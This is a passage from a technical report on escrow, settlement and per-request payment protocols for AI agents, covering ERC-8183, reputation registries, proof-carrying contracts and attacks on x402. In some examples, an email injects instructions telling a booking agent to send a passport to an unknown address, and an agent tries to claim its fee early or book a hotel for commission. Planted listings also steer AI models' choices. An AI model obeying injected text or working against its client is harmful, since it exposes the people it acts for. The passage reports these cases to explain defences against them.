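The outcome depends on whether Bob or Carol acts first. If Bob is about to write on the ticket ledger and Carol on the coin ledger, both ledgers will look the same afterwards in either order, so nobody could tell who was first. The same problem arises if one of them is only about to read a ledger, because reading leaves no record that the other can see. The only remaining possibility is that both are about to write on the same ledger, which will record who came first.

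Waiting does not help Carol, because when delays have no limit she cannot tell whether Bob is slow or has stopped for good. The result applies to any shared, tamper-proof data store, so the shared record does not have to be a blockchain. A group of companies could set one up for their agents, but each would have to trust it to record votes and keep them in order.

### Comparing the costs

| | Timelock protocol | Shared-ledger protocol |
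|---|---|---|
| Time to commit after voting starts | Up to *N*Δ | A fixed number of Δ, however many parties |
| Signature checks per contract | Up to about *N*² | *f* + 1 |
| When a failed deal ends | At the fixed deadline | When a party votes to abort |
| Honest party offline for too long | May lose an asset | Deal may fail |
| Ledger that everyone must use | None | One |

In the ticket deal, escrow takes up to Δ and the two successive transfers of the tickets up to 2Δ. The timelock vote can add 3Δ, for a total of 72 hours if Δ is 12 hours. With a fast shared ledger, the votes are available almost at once and the contracts need at most another Δ, so the total is about 48 hours. These are upper limits, and the deal would finish much sooner if everyone responded promptly.

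Herlihy and colleagues say that checking a signature takes 3,000 gas. With three parties, a timelock contract checks at most nine signatures, for 27,000 gas. In the protocol that uses a shared ledger, each contract checks 34 signatures if 100 validators run the ledger, for 102,000 gas. With ten parties, a timelock contract may have to check 100 signatures, for 300,000 gas, which is more than a contract in the shared-ledger protocol uses. The shared ledger usually costs more for small deals, but it protects parties whose messages arrive late.

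#### Paying for a deal that fails

Both protocols let any party cancel the deal by not voting, which ties up everyone else's assets for a while. Xue and Herlihy extended their premiums to deals with a broker. If Bob never puts the tickets in escrow, he must compensate Carol, whose coins are locked for nothing. He must also compensate Alice, although she has no coins or tickets in escrow, because she would otherwise owe Carol a premium for failing to pass on tickets that never arrived. If Bob puts the tickets in escrow but Alice fails to pass them on, she pays Carol.

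In a swap where every party trades with every other, a leader's premium grows exponentially with the number of parties. Adding rounds of smaller premiums beforehand makes it grow only in proportion to that number.

Auctions cause a different problem because a losing bidder can block the sale out of spite. If Alice auctions tickets and Bob outbids Carol, Carol can make the deal fail by refusing to vote. Making anyone who refuses to vote pay a premium could compensate Bob, but he would also have to pay if he rightly refused to vote because Alice tried to take his coins without giving him the tickets. Xue and Herlihy therefore designed a separate auction protocol, in which Alice creates one secret for each possible winner and the losing bidder cannot block the sale.

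### What developers have built and measured

Herlihy and colleagues derived their protocols' costs from sample code and did not run the protocols on real ledgers. Later experiments tested related systems. *Transactional Cross-Chain Smart Contract Invocations* (2023) adapts two-phase commit to blockchains and tests a prototype in which the client that starts the transaction also coordinates the commit. *Atomicity and Abstraction for Cross-Blockchain Interactions* (2024) reports a swap between the public test networks of Polygon and Fantom. The developers simulated its three-ledger exchange on a single ledger because they could not get enough test tokens.

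Carrying messages between ledgers can use far more gas than checking signatures. In a test with five blockchains, *XIR* (2026) found that each additional connection on a message's route added 344,658 gas, over 100 times the figure that Herlihy and colleagues use for one signature check. Switching between messaging systems added another 312,075. A complete route took a median of 16 seconds. If companies carried their votes this way, a normal deal could finish in minutes, and the 12-hour allowances would matter only when an agent or a ledger failed.

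## Escrow and the question of who certifies the work

A program on a ledger cannot check whether 90 boxes contain the right parts, so someone has to certify the delivery before the supplier gets its 900. Someone also has to hold the money until then, which is easier than certifying the delivery.

### How ordinary commerce separates delivery from payment

Companies have long used escrow agents for this. The manufacturer pays 900 to the agent, the agent tells the supplier that the money has arrived, and the supplier ships. The manufacturer has an agreed time to inspect the parts, and when it accepts them, the agent pays the supplier. The agent checks that it has the money and the agreed proof, usually a signed acceptance or a delivery record. It rarely judges the parts. If the companies disagree, it typically keeps the money until they give it matching instructions or a court or arbitrator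 decides. The supplier no longer has to worry that the manufacturer cannot pay, but both companies depend on the agent's honesty and solvency, and a dispute can freeze the 900 for months.

Exporters often use a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if it receives specified documents. The manufacturer's bank promises to pay the supplier 900 if the supplier presents, for example, an invoice, a transport document and an inspection certificate by a set date. The supplier ships the parts and presents the documents. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules, the bank has up to five banking days to check the documents against the terms of the letter. It pays if they match, without inspecting the goods. The manufacturer repays the bank and uses the transport document to claim the parts.

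The supplier thus has a bank's promise to pay instead of an unfamiliar buyer's. However, if the papers are in order, the bank must pay even for 90 boxes of scrap, unless there is clear evidence of fraud. It may also refuse to pay for perfect parts if the invoice gives the wrong quantity. The manufacturer can insist on a certificate from an independent inspector, but then its protection depends on how reliable the inspector is.

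Currency trades are simpler to protect because both sides of the exchange are money. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after the German payment system had shut for the day, when it was still morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and were waiting for dollars, but its correspondent bank in New York then stopped making payments. The remedy is payment-versus-payment settlement, in which one currency transfer becomes final only if the other does.

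CLS, a settlement institution for large banks that opened in 2002, keeps accounts for its members in each currency. It checks that both members can cover a currency trade, then updates both members' accounts or neither. If a member fails before settlement, its counterparty keeps its own currency but may have to replace the trade at a worse price. The method works because one institution keeps both accounts, so it can't be used to exchange money for parts in a warehouse.

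### ERC-8183, state by state

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible ledgers. Their draft, from February 2026, describes a smart contract that holds a client's money until an evaluator gives its verdict on the provider's work. The evaluator is an address on the ledger, and the company, person, AI agent or program that controls that address gives the verdict. (They call the design the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but it is separate from the shopping protocol of that name from OpenAI and Stripe.)

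A job is always in one of six states:

| State | Who has the money | Who may do what next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client | Client or provider sets the price; client pays the money in or rejects the job |
| Funded | Contract | Provider submits the work; evaluator rejects the job; after the deadline, anyone triggers a refund |
| Submitted | Contract | Evaluator completes or rejects the job; after the deadline, anyone triggers a refund |
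| Completed | Provider, less any fee | Final |
| Rejected | Client | Final |
| Expired | Client | Final |

Suppose that on Monday the manufacturer's agent opens a job with the supplier as provider, an inspection company as evaluator and Friday at 17:00 as the deadline. The two sides set the price at 900, and the agent pays it into escrow. On Wednesday the haulier delivers the 90 units, and the supplier submits a hash of the signed delivery note. The contract publishes the hash but does not check the note or the parts.

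On Thursday the inspectors count and test the parts. If they approve, the contract pays the supplier 900, or 891 if the platform charges 1%. If they reject the parts, the contract refunds the manufacturer 900 but has no step for returning the parts, so the supplier has to get them back by other means.

Unlike a human escrow agent, the contract cannot get stuck in a dispute, because anyone can trigger a refund once the deadline has passed. The tradeoff is that a rejection or expiry is final, since Crapis and colleagues include no arbitration.

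### How the supplier can deliver and not get paid

Crapis and colleagues say that the client cannot withdraw money from escrow on its own, which protects a provider that has started work. But they also let the client act as the evaluator. In that case, the manufacturer could receive the parts on Wednesday, reject them on Thursday, keep them and get the 900 back. It could even reject the job while the lorry was on its way, because an evaluator may reject a job before the provider has submitted anything.

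The client has to set the evaluator's address when it creates the job, so the supplier can look it up before shipping. However, an address does not show who controls it, and the manufacturer could use a second address of its own. The supplier therefore needs an evaluator whose address it already knows from a reliable source.

#### An evaluator that stays silent

The supplier can also lose its payment if an honest evaluator fails to act. If the inspection company's agent crashes on Thursday and is still down at 17:00 on Friday, anyone can trigger the refund, although the manufacturer has had the parts since Wednesday. A manufacturer that acts as its own evaluator can get the refund just by waiting, without lying about the parts.

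Under the draft rules, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has triggered the refund. The outcome then depends on whether the ledger records the approval or the refund first. An agent that wants its principal's money back can prepare the refund request in advance.

A longer deadline gives the evaluator more time but also keeps the manufacturer's money locked for longer if the supplier never delivers. In a discussion of *ERC-8183* on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant argued for the opposite default, in which the provider gets paid unless someone objects. Objections should be rare in a healthy economy, so most deals would need fewer steps. But a supplier that sent empty boxes would then get paid if the evaluator crashed, so the choice of default determines who bears the loss when the evaluator doesn't respond.

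#### Hooks that block the verdict

A client can attach an extra program, called a hook, to a job. The hook runs before and after most actions. It might check a provider's reputation before the client pays, or move another asset in the same transaction. If the hook fails, the ledger undoes the whole action. On a single ledger, this makes the payment into escrow and the other transfer atomic.

The same feature lets a faulty or malicious hook block every action except the refund. Crapis and colleagues exempt the refund from hooks so that the client can always recover its money after the deadline. They advise clients to audit hooks, but the supplier has more reason to do so, since the client chooses the hook. If the manufacturer picked a hook that accepted the delivery note but blocked the evaluator's approval, the job would expire and the manufacturer would get its 900 back.

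#### What the sample code adds

The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with the draft reduces this risk by allowing only hooks that an administrator has approved. But it also lets whoever holds the top administrative role replace the program while it holds other people's money, and it lets administrators raise the combined fees to up to 100% of the price before a job completes.

The code also pays the evaluator's fee only on completion. With a fee of 2%, the inspection company would earn 18 for approving the parts and nothing for rejecting them.

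Another difference is that the sample code omits a price check that protects the manufacturer. Under the written rules, the client states the price it expects when it pays, and the payment fails if the provider has changed the price. Without this check, if the manufacturer had authorized the contract to take up to 1,000, the supplier could raise the price from 900 to 1,000 just before the payment. An agent can protect its principal by authorizing exactly 900.

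### When the provider needs the client's capital

Some providers need the client's money to do the work. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent that exchanges one digital currency for another, and they design a hook for it. Suppose the manufacturer has 900 in USDC, but the supplier wants DAI. Both are digital tokens that aim to be worth a dollar. An exchange agent offers to convert the money for a fee of 5:

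1. The manufacturer pays the fee of 5 into escrow. In the same transaction, the hook sends 900 USDC straight to the exchange agent.
2. The exchange agent uses it to obtain 900 DAI.
3. When the exchange agent submits its work, the hook takes the 900 DAI and holds it.
4. If the evaluator approves, the exchange agent gets the fee and the supplier gets the DAI.

If the exchange agent submits nothing, the manufacturer can recover only the 5 USDC. No step returns the 900 USDC, because neither the contract nor the hook holds it.

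The manufacturer can lose its capital even if the exchange agent does everything right. If the evaluator rejects the work or does not respond by the deadline, the exchange agent gets the 900 DAI back and the manufacturer again gets only its fee. Crapis and colleagues list this return of tokens to the provider as a key property of the design. They also warn that only users who understand the trade-offs should use such hooks.

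The exchange agent could cover the loss by posting collateral worth at least 900. For two tokens on the same ledger, a simpler solution is a single transaction that exchanges both or neither.

### Linking one job to another

Each ERC-8183 job stands alone, so the contract could pay the supplier 900 even if the haulier's job for 60 had failed. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* asked for linked jobs, with an investment as the example. In one job, an agent would invest a client's money within agreed limits on risk. In a later job, an evaluator would check whether the investment had kept its promised terms, and the agent might close it. The participant proposed three rules:

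- The closing job has the same client, provider and evaluator as the opening job.
- An opening job has at most one active closing job.
- The closing job can start only after the opening job has reached a required state.

The participant left open whether this belonged in the standard itself or in an extension. The February draft has no such feature. The proposal would not help the manufacturer anyway, since its two jobs have different providers.

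On a single ledger, the existing rules allow a workaround. The evaluator can be a program, so the manufacturer could appoint one program for both jobs and write it to approve both in one transaction or neither. Either the supplier and the haulier would both get paid, or neither would. If one job had already expired, the joint approval would fail and the other job would expire too.

However, this makes only the payments atomic. If the haulier damaged the parts on the way, the supplier would lose its 900 because of a company it had not chosen. The supplier might reasonably refuse such terms or charge more for accepting them.

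### Finding an evaluator to trust

Crapis and colleagues let the parties choose an evaluator, and much of the difficulty lies in that choice. One forum participant had run a similar system outside a ledger since December 2025, with an AI coordinator as the evaluator. It had taken many attempts to make the evaluator reliable for subjective tasks such as research and creative work. Open markets also quickly filled with low-effort submissions, so the operators began to require a minimum trust score.

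A developer of verification software proposed replacing the single AI evaluator with a panel and reported a small test of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat). The models agreed on 49 of 50 clear-cut cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. Two of them were almost equally strict, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests. The developer also wrote the borderline cases. Agreement does not show that a verdict is right, and a panel that reads only a delivery note cannot check what was delivered.

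#### Can an evaluator's reputation be trusted?

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend guarding against malicious evaluators through staking, where the evaluator puts its own money at risk, or through reputation. They point to ERC-8004, a standard for public registries in which agents record their identities and others rate them.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people use these registries. They collected all registrations and ratings on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base ledgers from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

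The study also shows how hard it is to connect a rating with paid work. On Base, 669 ratings included an identifier for a payment through x402, a protocol for paying per web request. For 668 of them, the money went to the same address, a shared escrow run by the Agent Commerce Protocol. This system resembles ERC-8183 and has a client, a provider, an optional evaluator, and refunds for failed or expired jobs.

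An outsider can confirm that each of these payments entered the escrow, but cannot tell which agent it was for. The deposit has no job number, and the later record that marks a job as funded does not identify the deposit. The escrow records which provider it pays for each job, but none of the providers' payment addresses matched a wallet that an agent had declared in the registry. A rating can therefore cite a real payment that was for someone else's work.

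Even these weak links were rare. The 669 ratings made up 0.5% of all ratings on Base, and about 99% of ratings there cited neither a payment nor a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment x402 uses.

The median cost of submitting a fake rating was only $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can erase an agent's score. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

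Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged groups with a common source of funds, which accounted for 90.6% of reviewers on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 86.8% of the rated agents there with none. A common source does not prove collusion, since strangers may have withdrawn money from the same exchange. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof and the same share of those with no evidence, so citing a payment did not make a rating look more trustworthy.

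A manufacturer's agent choosing an inspection company would therefore learn very little from the company's average score in this registry. ERC-8004 provides for a separate registry of independent checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of that registry on the three ledgers.

### Paying on recorded evidence

Escrow can also depend on records of what an agent did, which reduces the need for a verdict. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose a system in which the parties agree in advance on the records that will count as proof, such as an order receipt. The client's money goes into escrow, and the provider's agent collects evidence as it works:

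- **Website records.** A tool called TLSNotary produces cryptographic proof of what an agent and a website sent each other over an encrypted connection.
- **Hardware records.** Trusted hardware, a processor area that runs known code, can prove to outsiders which code the agent ran.
- **Signed hashes.** These show whether anyone has changed the agent's inputs, outputs or settings.

A group of validators checks the evidence, and the system puts a hash of the whole bundle on a ledger. If the bundle meets the agreed conditions, the escrow pays the provider. If the check fails or takes too long, the client gets a refund.

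The system requires more checking as the price rises. For payments under $10, it may accept a simple receipt. From $10 to $1,000, it requires the full bundle. Above $1,000, it adds more witnesses or trusted hardware and waits longer before it treats a payment as final. If the manufacturer paid in dollars, its orders for 900 and 60 would both fall into the middle tier.

For the order of parts, TLSNotary could prove that the warehouse's website had reported "90 units dispatched", but not that the report was true or that the parts were any good. Goenka and colleagues leave judging the quality of an agent's work to future research, including how to catch lazy or invented output that passes the technical checks.

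They also present trusted hardware as a defense against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. But an agent can be tricked this way while running the approved code, and the hardware would still confirm that the approved code was running.

In the paper's security analysis, a payment component holds the keys to the escrowed money and acts on instructions from TessPay's ledger. The manufacturer and the supplier would therefore still have to trust the operators of both, as well as the witnesses. *TessPay* describes an architecture and possible attacks but reports no measurements.

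### Replacing the verdict with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) goes further and lets a program determine when to release the money. The parties write their agreement as precise clauses that must always hold and a goal that triggers payment when it is met. The provider's agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break any clause, whatever response it gets. Such a proof can be hard to find but is easy to check, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

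Both parties can inspect the Airlock's code and use trusted hardware to confirm that this exact code is running. Neither has to trust the other's agent, which may be dishonest or under an attacker's control.

#### Booking a trip

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa within 30 days. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The contract's three clauses let the agent commit at most €2,000 of the family's travel budget, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model and prompt that both sides have agreed on.

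1. The agency's agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses, because the hotel has no rating and the agent cannot prove that it qualifies.
2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
3. It requests a rating for Hotel Aurora, gets an 8 and books a night for €900.
4. An email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to comply, and the Airlock refuses.
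5. The agent claims its fee too early. The Airlock refuses again, because the consulate has not yet granted the visa.
6. The agent sends the passport to the consulate, which grants the visa. With all three nights booked, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family.

For example, to satisfy the budget clause, an agent that has already reserved an amount *b* and wants to make a booking that can cost at most *q* must prove that *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000. After the €900 booking, it can prove this for another at €600, which brings the total to €1,500, but not for one at €1,200. The Airlock records each reservation before it sends the payment instruction, and the payment provider must not charge more than the stated limit. The family therefore spends no more than the reserved total, which cannot exceed €2,000.

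This design solves the silent evaluator problem for any goal the agent can prove from the records. The family cannot withhold the fee by failing to respond, and the agency cannot collect it early. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the Airlock will have started either the payment or the refund by the deadline. The proof assumes that the software works as specified and that its records match the world.

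#### What the proof does not cover

The assumption about records is the hardest to guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel's authentic confirmation can still turn out to be false, because the hotel may cancel later. They guarantee only that the goal holds when the payment starts, so if the hotel cancels the next day, the agency already has its €300.

The contract also does not undo completed steps. If the consulate refuses the visa, the Airlock returns the €300 fee but does not cancel the hotel bookings. The family could still owe up to €2,000 for rooms it cannot use, and the agency gets nothing for its work. A clause allowing only refundable bookings would help the family, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it before signing.

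Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every proof could be correct even if the trip were useless. They suggest using AI assistants to search for such gaps before the parties sign.

Matters of judgment also remain difficult. Under the contract, the agreed AI model's rating counts as the truth, so a hotel could write its description to get a high score from that model. An agent may also do the work but not get paid because it fails to find the required proof before the deadline. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but have not measured how often agents find the proofs they need.

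For the manufacturer's order, the goal could be a signed certificate from the inspection company for 90 sound units. The supplier could collect its 900 as soon as the Airlock recorded the certificate, even if the manufacturer's agent was offline. But the proof would be just as valid if the inspectors were careless or had taken a bribe.

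## Paying per request and the gap between payment and delivery

Escrow with an evaluator can make sense for an order worth 900, but not for a one-cent purchase. Suppose that before ordering, the manufacturer's agent needs to buy a credit report on the supplier from a data company that charges $0.01 per report online. Opening an account or an escrow job would cost more than the report. With the x402 protocol, the agent can attach the payment to the web request. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to API Evangelist's *x402*.

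### How an x402 payment works

Programs request data from web servers through HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. One of its status codes, 402 or "Payment Required", went almost unused for decades. In x402, a server uses it to quote a price. The protocol is now in its second version. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025), in *Introducing x402 V2*, explain that all payment data now travels in headers, the labelled fields that accompany a web message, and that developers can add optional extensions without changing the core. Buying the credit report takes seven steps:

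1. **Request.** The agent asks the data company's server for the report.
2. **Price quote.** The server replies with code 402 and a header that states the price, the currency, the ledger and the address to pay.
3. **Signed authorization.** The agent signs a permission to move 0.01 USDC to that address, then repeats its request with the permission attached. The permission has a deadline and a single-use number, so the ledger will accept it only once.
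4. **Verification.** The server passes the permission to a facilitator, a service that deals with the ledger for it. The facilitator checks the signature and the agent's balance but does not reserve any money.
5. **Service.** The server prepares the report.
6. **Settlement.** The server asks the facilitator to collect the payment, and the facilitator submits the permission to the ledger.
7. **Response.** The server sends the report and a receipt.

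This is the "exact" scheme, which is for fixed prices. x402's *Payment Schemes* also describes "upto", in which the agent authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. That suits AI services, whose costs depend on the length of the answer.

Reppel and colleagues reported over 100 million payments by December 2025. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 130 million by May 2026, with 54% on the Base ledger and 35% on Solana. Monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since.

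### Why payment and delivery are not atomic

A web server can answer within milliseconds, but a ledger needs seconds to record a payment and longer to make it final. The ledger may also drop a very recent payment after the agent has read the credit report it paid for, and nobody can take the report back. The facilitator cannot solve this problem because, unlike the third party in optimistic fair exchange, it can neither produce a missing report nor cancel one already delivered.

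Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* offers verification and settlement as separate calls, and sellers' software differs in when it settles relative to delivery. In a guide from Monad, a ledger developer, the server delivers first and then settles. In Polygon's guide, the server settles before it responds. A software package on Hex does the work, settles and then responds, and it does not charge the buyer if the work fails. A library documented on Docs.rs lets the server settle in the background while it sends the response.

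If the data company delivers the report before settling the payment, it may never get its cent, for example because the agent has since spent its balance. If it settles first, the agent may pay and get nothing because the server has crashed or the company is dishonest. If the company prepares the report, settles and then delivers, it risks only wasted work, but the agent still pays before seeing the report.

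A single cent hardly matters to either side, but an agent may send thousands of requests, and some, such as long AI computations, are expensive for the seller to run.

### What can go wrong in practice

Ling and colleagues set out five conditions, or invariants, that a correct x402 payment should satisfy:

- **Payment integrity:** for every delivery, the ledger has confirmed a payment from that buyer to that seller.
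- **Value consistency:** the payment covers the agreed price.
- **Context binding:** an authorization works only for the item the buyer signed it for.
- **Authorization uniqueness:** an authorization buys one delivery, however many requests carry it.
- **Execution conservation:** the seller starts costly work only after the ledger has confirmed the payment or locked the money.

None of these requires a seller to deliver after being paid. They mostly protect sellers, and both main security studies of x402 found ways to break them.

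#### Payments that disappear

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 payment requests made in 48 configurations, on a simulated ledger and a public test ledger. It also examines three software kits for sellers and four live services that accept test money. When a server delivered before the ledger had confirmed the payment, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid, even with an honest facilitator.

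This figure comes from a simulation that assumed a 5% chance that the ledger would drop a recent payment, so it largely restates that assumption and does not show how often sellers lose money in practice. Li and colleagues saw no such reversal on the public test ledger during their measurements. The simulation does show that sellers who deliver early take on whatever risk of reversal the ledger has. A dishonest facilitator would be a much bigger problem, because it could confirm payments that never took place. In that case, every delivery went unpaid.

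Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. Ling and colleagues found that one of nine official x402 add-ons for web servers did not collect payment when the server redirected the buyer to another address, a common way to deliver files. The buyer got the file free, and an audit would not have revealed the loss because the ledger had no record of the authorization.

#### One payment, several deliveries

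A ledger accepts each authorization once, but a server can still deliver several times for it. Li and colleagues sent one of the live services 1,000 simultaneous copies of a request with the same $0.001 payment. In the most extreme round, the service answered 248 of them with the paid content, while the ledger recorded one payment. The server had not checked whether it had already seen the authorization.

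The failure was rarer on the real Base ledger. Ling and colleagues set up their own shop with Coinbase's facilitator and ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. In three of the rounds, the shop delivered twice for one payment. Repeated requests need not be malicious, since software often resends a request when the reply is slow.

Paid content can also leak after a correct sale, because many websites use intermediary servers that store responses and reuse them for later visitors. In a test by Li and colleagues, one common server program with storage switched on gave the paid content to all 1,000 visitors who had not paid. When the seller's response included an instruction not to store it, none of those visitors got the content.

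#### A payment for the wrong item

The signed authorization names the payee and the amount but not the item, so an agent could pay for one credit report and use the authorization to get a different one at the same price. This worked in all 100 of Ling and colleagues' trials, and none of the four official software kits they examined had a reliable check against it.

The seller still receives the right amount, so the direct loss is small. But a buyer could use a payment for an ordinary item to get around a stock limit or an access rule on another item at the same price. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues surveyed a public directory of x402 services and found that 38% of the 868 websites sold several items at the same price. These sellers could be exposed, but the figure does not show how many have suffered losses.

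#### Costly work without secured money

The largest losses came from AI services that charge by use. Such a service cannot calculate the price until the answer is complete, so it may stream the answer and collect payment afterwards.

Ling and colleagues tested this on a service run by the software company Thirdweb. They authorized one cent and sent 50 requests at once. Every request passed the check, because the service had not yet charged for any of the others. The service produced answers worth 4.7 cents but collected only about a tenth of a cent, leaving 97.8% of the value unpaid.

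In another test, the facilitator's own safety limit caused the loss. The facilitator would settle only ten payments per second but verified them much faster, so the service answered all 50 requests in a burst and collected payment for only five. The limit should have made the service refuse requests instead.

#### Payment without delivery

Buyers can also pay and receive nothing. An x402 authorization for USDC is valid no matter who submits it to the ledger, so a company that handles the server's web traffic could submit it before the facilitator does. The money still goes to the seller, but when the facilitator tries to collect, the ledger rejects the used authorization, and the server doesn't deliver because it has no record of a successful payment. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a live service, where the buyer lost 0.0001 in test money.

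A dishonest seller can keep the payment and send nothing. Li and colleagues leave fully malicious sellers out of their analysis, and the attackers in Ling and colleagues' study are buyers, eavesdroppers and people who can influence the ledger. Agents may be easy to steer to a dishonest seller. Li and colleagues added one listing with a carefully worded description to each of 12 categories in a directory, and three AI models chose the added listing 69% to 72% of the time.

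### Repairs and fixes so far

Most of these failures have known remedies, and the two studies largely agree on them.

To tie the payment to the purchase, Ling and colleagues propose that the agent also sign a hash of its complete request. An authorization for the supplier's credit report would then be invalid for anything else. Li and colleagues would add the facilitator's identity, so that only the facilitator could submit the authorization. They found that one x402 contract for variable prices already made this check, but the equivalent fixed-price contract did not.

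Before delivering an item, the server should record the payment's identity and the item in one indivisible step, and it should refuse to treat a second request with the same payment as a new sale. If an honest agent asks again because the first response got lost, the server can resend the same item, as in Helland's method for repeated orders.

**Sellers should lock the buyer's money before doing costly work.** The buyer of an AI answer could place the maximum price in escrow, and the seller would later take the actual cost and return the rest. A cheaper option is to finish the answer but withhold it until the payment settles. A buyer who doesn't pay then gets nothing, although the seller still loses the cost of the work. Before accepting a request, the seller should also check that the facilitator has the capacity to settle the payment.

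**Sellers can wait for finality.** In Li and colleagues' simulation, with a new block every two seconds, waiting for three blocks took a median of 6.0 seconds and eliminated nearly all the losses. Waiting for twelve took 25.1 seconds. For Base, they recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for purchases above $10. Waiting does not help if the facilitator lies about the number of blocks, so a careful seller would check the ledger directly.

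Ling and colleagues built a version of x402 that limits the cost of each request, adjusts prices for hidden computation and collects payment in stages while the AI model writes its answer. None of the 500 attack attempts in their test succeeded, which suggests a success rate below 0.6% for attacks of the same kinds. The protections added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The test did not cover payments used for the wrong item, because preventing that requires changing what the agent signs.

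Vendors have repaired some of the flaws:

| Problem | Fix on record |
|---|---|
| Duplicate settlement on Solana | Since March 2026, x402's software has remembered recent payments for 120 seconds |
| Invalid signatures when Coinbase's software kit signs several payments at once | Coinbase corrected the kit in February 2026 |
| Repeated requests after a lost reply | An optional extension gives each payment an identifier |
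| Disputes over what the seller offered or delivered | An optional extension adds signed offers and receipts |

The last two appear in x402's documentation. According to x402's *Extensions Overview*, extensions leave the core payment flow unchanged, so they don't protect sellers who don't install them. Ling and colleagues reported the four settlement flaws they found to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Their paper records no fix that ties a payment to its item.

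### Payment channels

Waiting six seconds for every credit report would be slow, and the ledger's fee could exceed the report's price. A payment channel avoids both problems by using the ledger only when the channel opens and closes.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent locks $100 on a ledger, and the two companies control that money jointly. The opening balance is $100 for the manufacturer and nothing for the data company. After a purchase for $10, both companies sign a new balance of $90 and $10, without recording it on the ledger. They can do this thousands of times. At the end, either company submits the latest signed balance, and the ledger divides the money accordingly.

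The manufacturer could try to cheat by submitting the old balance, which gives it $100 and the data company nothing. The ledger therefore waits for a fixed period before it pays out, so that the data company can submit a more recent balance. The data company has to be online to do this, or pay a watchtower to do it.

In May 2026, x402 added a simpler kind of channel, in which money flows only one way. As *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) explains, the buyer first deposits money in escrow, then attaches to each request a signed voucher for the total owed so far. The voucher is for $0.01 after one credit report, $0.02 after two, and $3.00 after 300. The data company can check a voucher without consulting the ledger, and it needs to redeem only the latest one. If the buyer deposited $10 and stops after 300 reports, it gets $7 back.

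The deposit also addresses unsecured work, as long as the seller accepts no voucher for more than the deposit. But a voucher doesn't guarantee delivery. If the data company takes the voucher for the 301st report and then disappears, the agent loses a cent. Like the gradual exchange described earlier, vouchers work well for 300 cheap reports but badly for one expensive answer.

### A402: paying only for completed work

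Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Five Attacks*, try to remove even this risk in *A402*. They point out that an ordinary channel tracks balances but not whether the seller has done the work. If the buyer signs a new balance first, the seller can keep the money and do nothing. If the seller works first, the buyer can refuse to sign.

A402 combines a payment channel with an adaptor signature and trusted hardware that runs the seller's service. An adaptor signature starts out incomplete, so a ledger would reject it until someone adds a secret number to make it valid.

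In the version that A402 uses, adding a secret *t* to the incomplete signature *p* gives the complete signature, *s* = *p* + *t*. Anyone who has both *p* and *s* can therefore calculate *t* = *s* − *p*. The seller also supplies a number derived from *t*, which lets the buyer's side check in advance that *t* will complete the signature but does not reveal *t*. A secret thus links two events, as in a hash lock.

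A program called the vault, which also runs in trusted hardware, manages the channel for the buyer. A purchase of one credit report would proceed as follows:

1. The vault reserves $0.01 of the agent's balance and sends the request to the data company.
2. The data company's trusted hardware produces the report and picks a random secret. It encrypts the report with that secret and sends it to the vault, together with an incomplete signature that the same secret would complete.
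3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a payment that the data company can collect only by using the secret.
4. The data company reveals the secret. The vault decrypts the report, passes it to the agent and credits the data company with $0.01.

If the data company never replies, the reservation expires. If it replies but does not reveal the secret, it cannot collect the money. The agent can then close the channel through the ledger and recover its balance after the waiting period.

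If the vault stops responding after step 3, the data company can still collect its payment on the ledger, but only by revealing the secret that decrypts the report. To collect, it must complete the signature, which makes the complete signature public. Once the vault is running again, it can subtract the incomplete signature from the complete one to obtain the secret and decrypt the report.

#### Speed and cost

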